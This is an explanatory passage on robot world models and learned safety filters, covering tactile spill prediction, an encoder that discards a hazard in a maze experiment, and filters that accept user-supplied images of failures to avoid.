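Kim and colleagues also had a robot pour from an opaque bottle that could be full of rice or empty, similar to the example of the two cups. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model that used only camera images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the actions that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake only once.

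Sometimes the camera records a hazard but the encoder discards it. Mootz and colleagues tested this with a simulated ball in a maze that contained a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and hit the block in the other. A filter on the world model's ordinary latent state treated both scenes the same in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs.

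With every filter set to miss about 2% of harmful actions, the filter on the ordinary latent state refused 30% of safe actions, and the one with its own encoder refused 16%. When the filters ran alongside a planner, the ball reached 39% of the reachable goals with the first filter and 72% with the second, the same as with no filter. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. The encoder needed a separate objective to keep the block in its latent state.

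A labeled image also shows only one moment. A frame of a gripper touching a plate looks the same before and after the gripper has touched raw chicken, and a frame of an open fridge doesn't show how long it has been open. Most filters of this kind cover a fixed set of failures, so adding a new one requires retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting the user give the running robot an image of what to avoid. A user could then rule out spilling a cup of seeds, provided they know the seeds are there.
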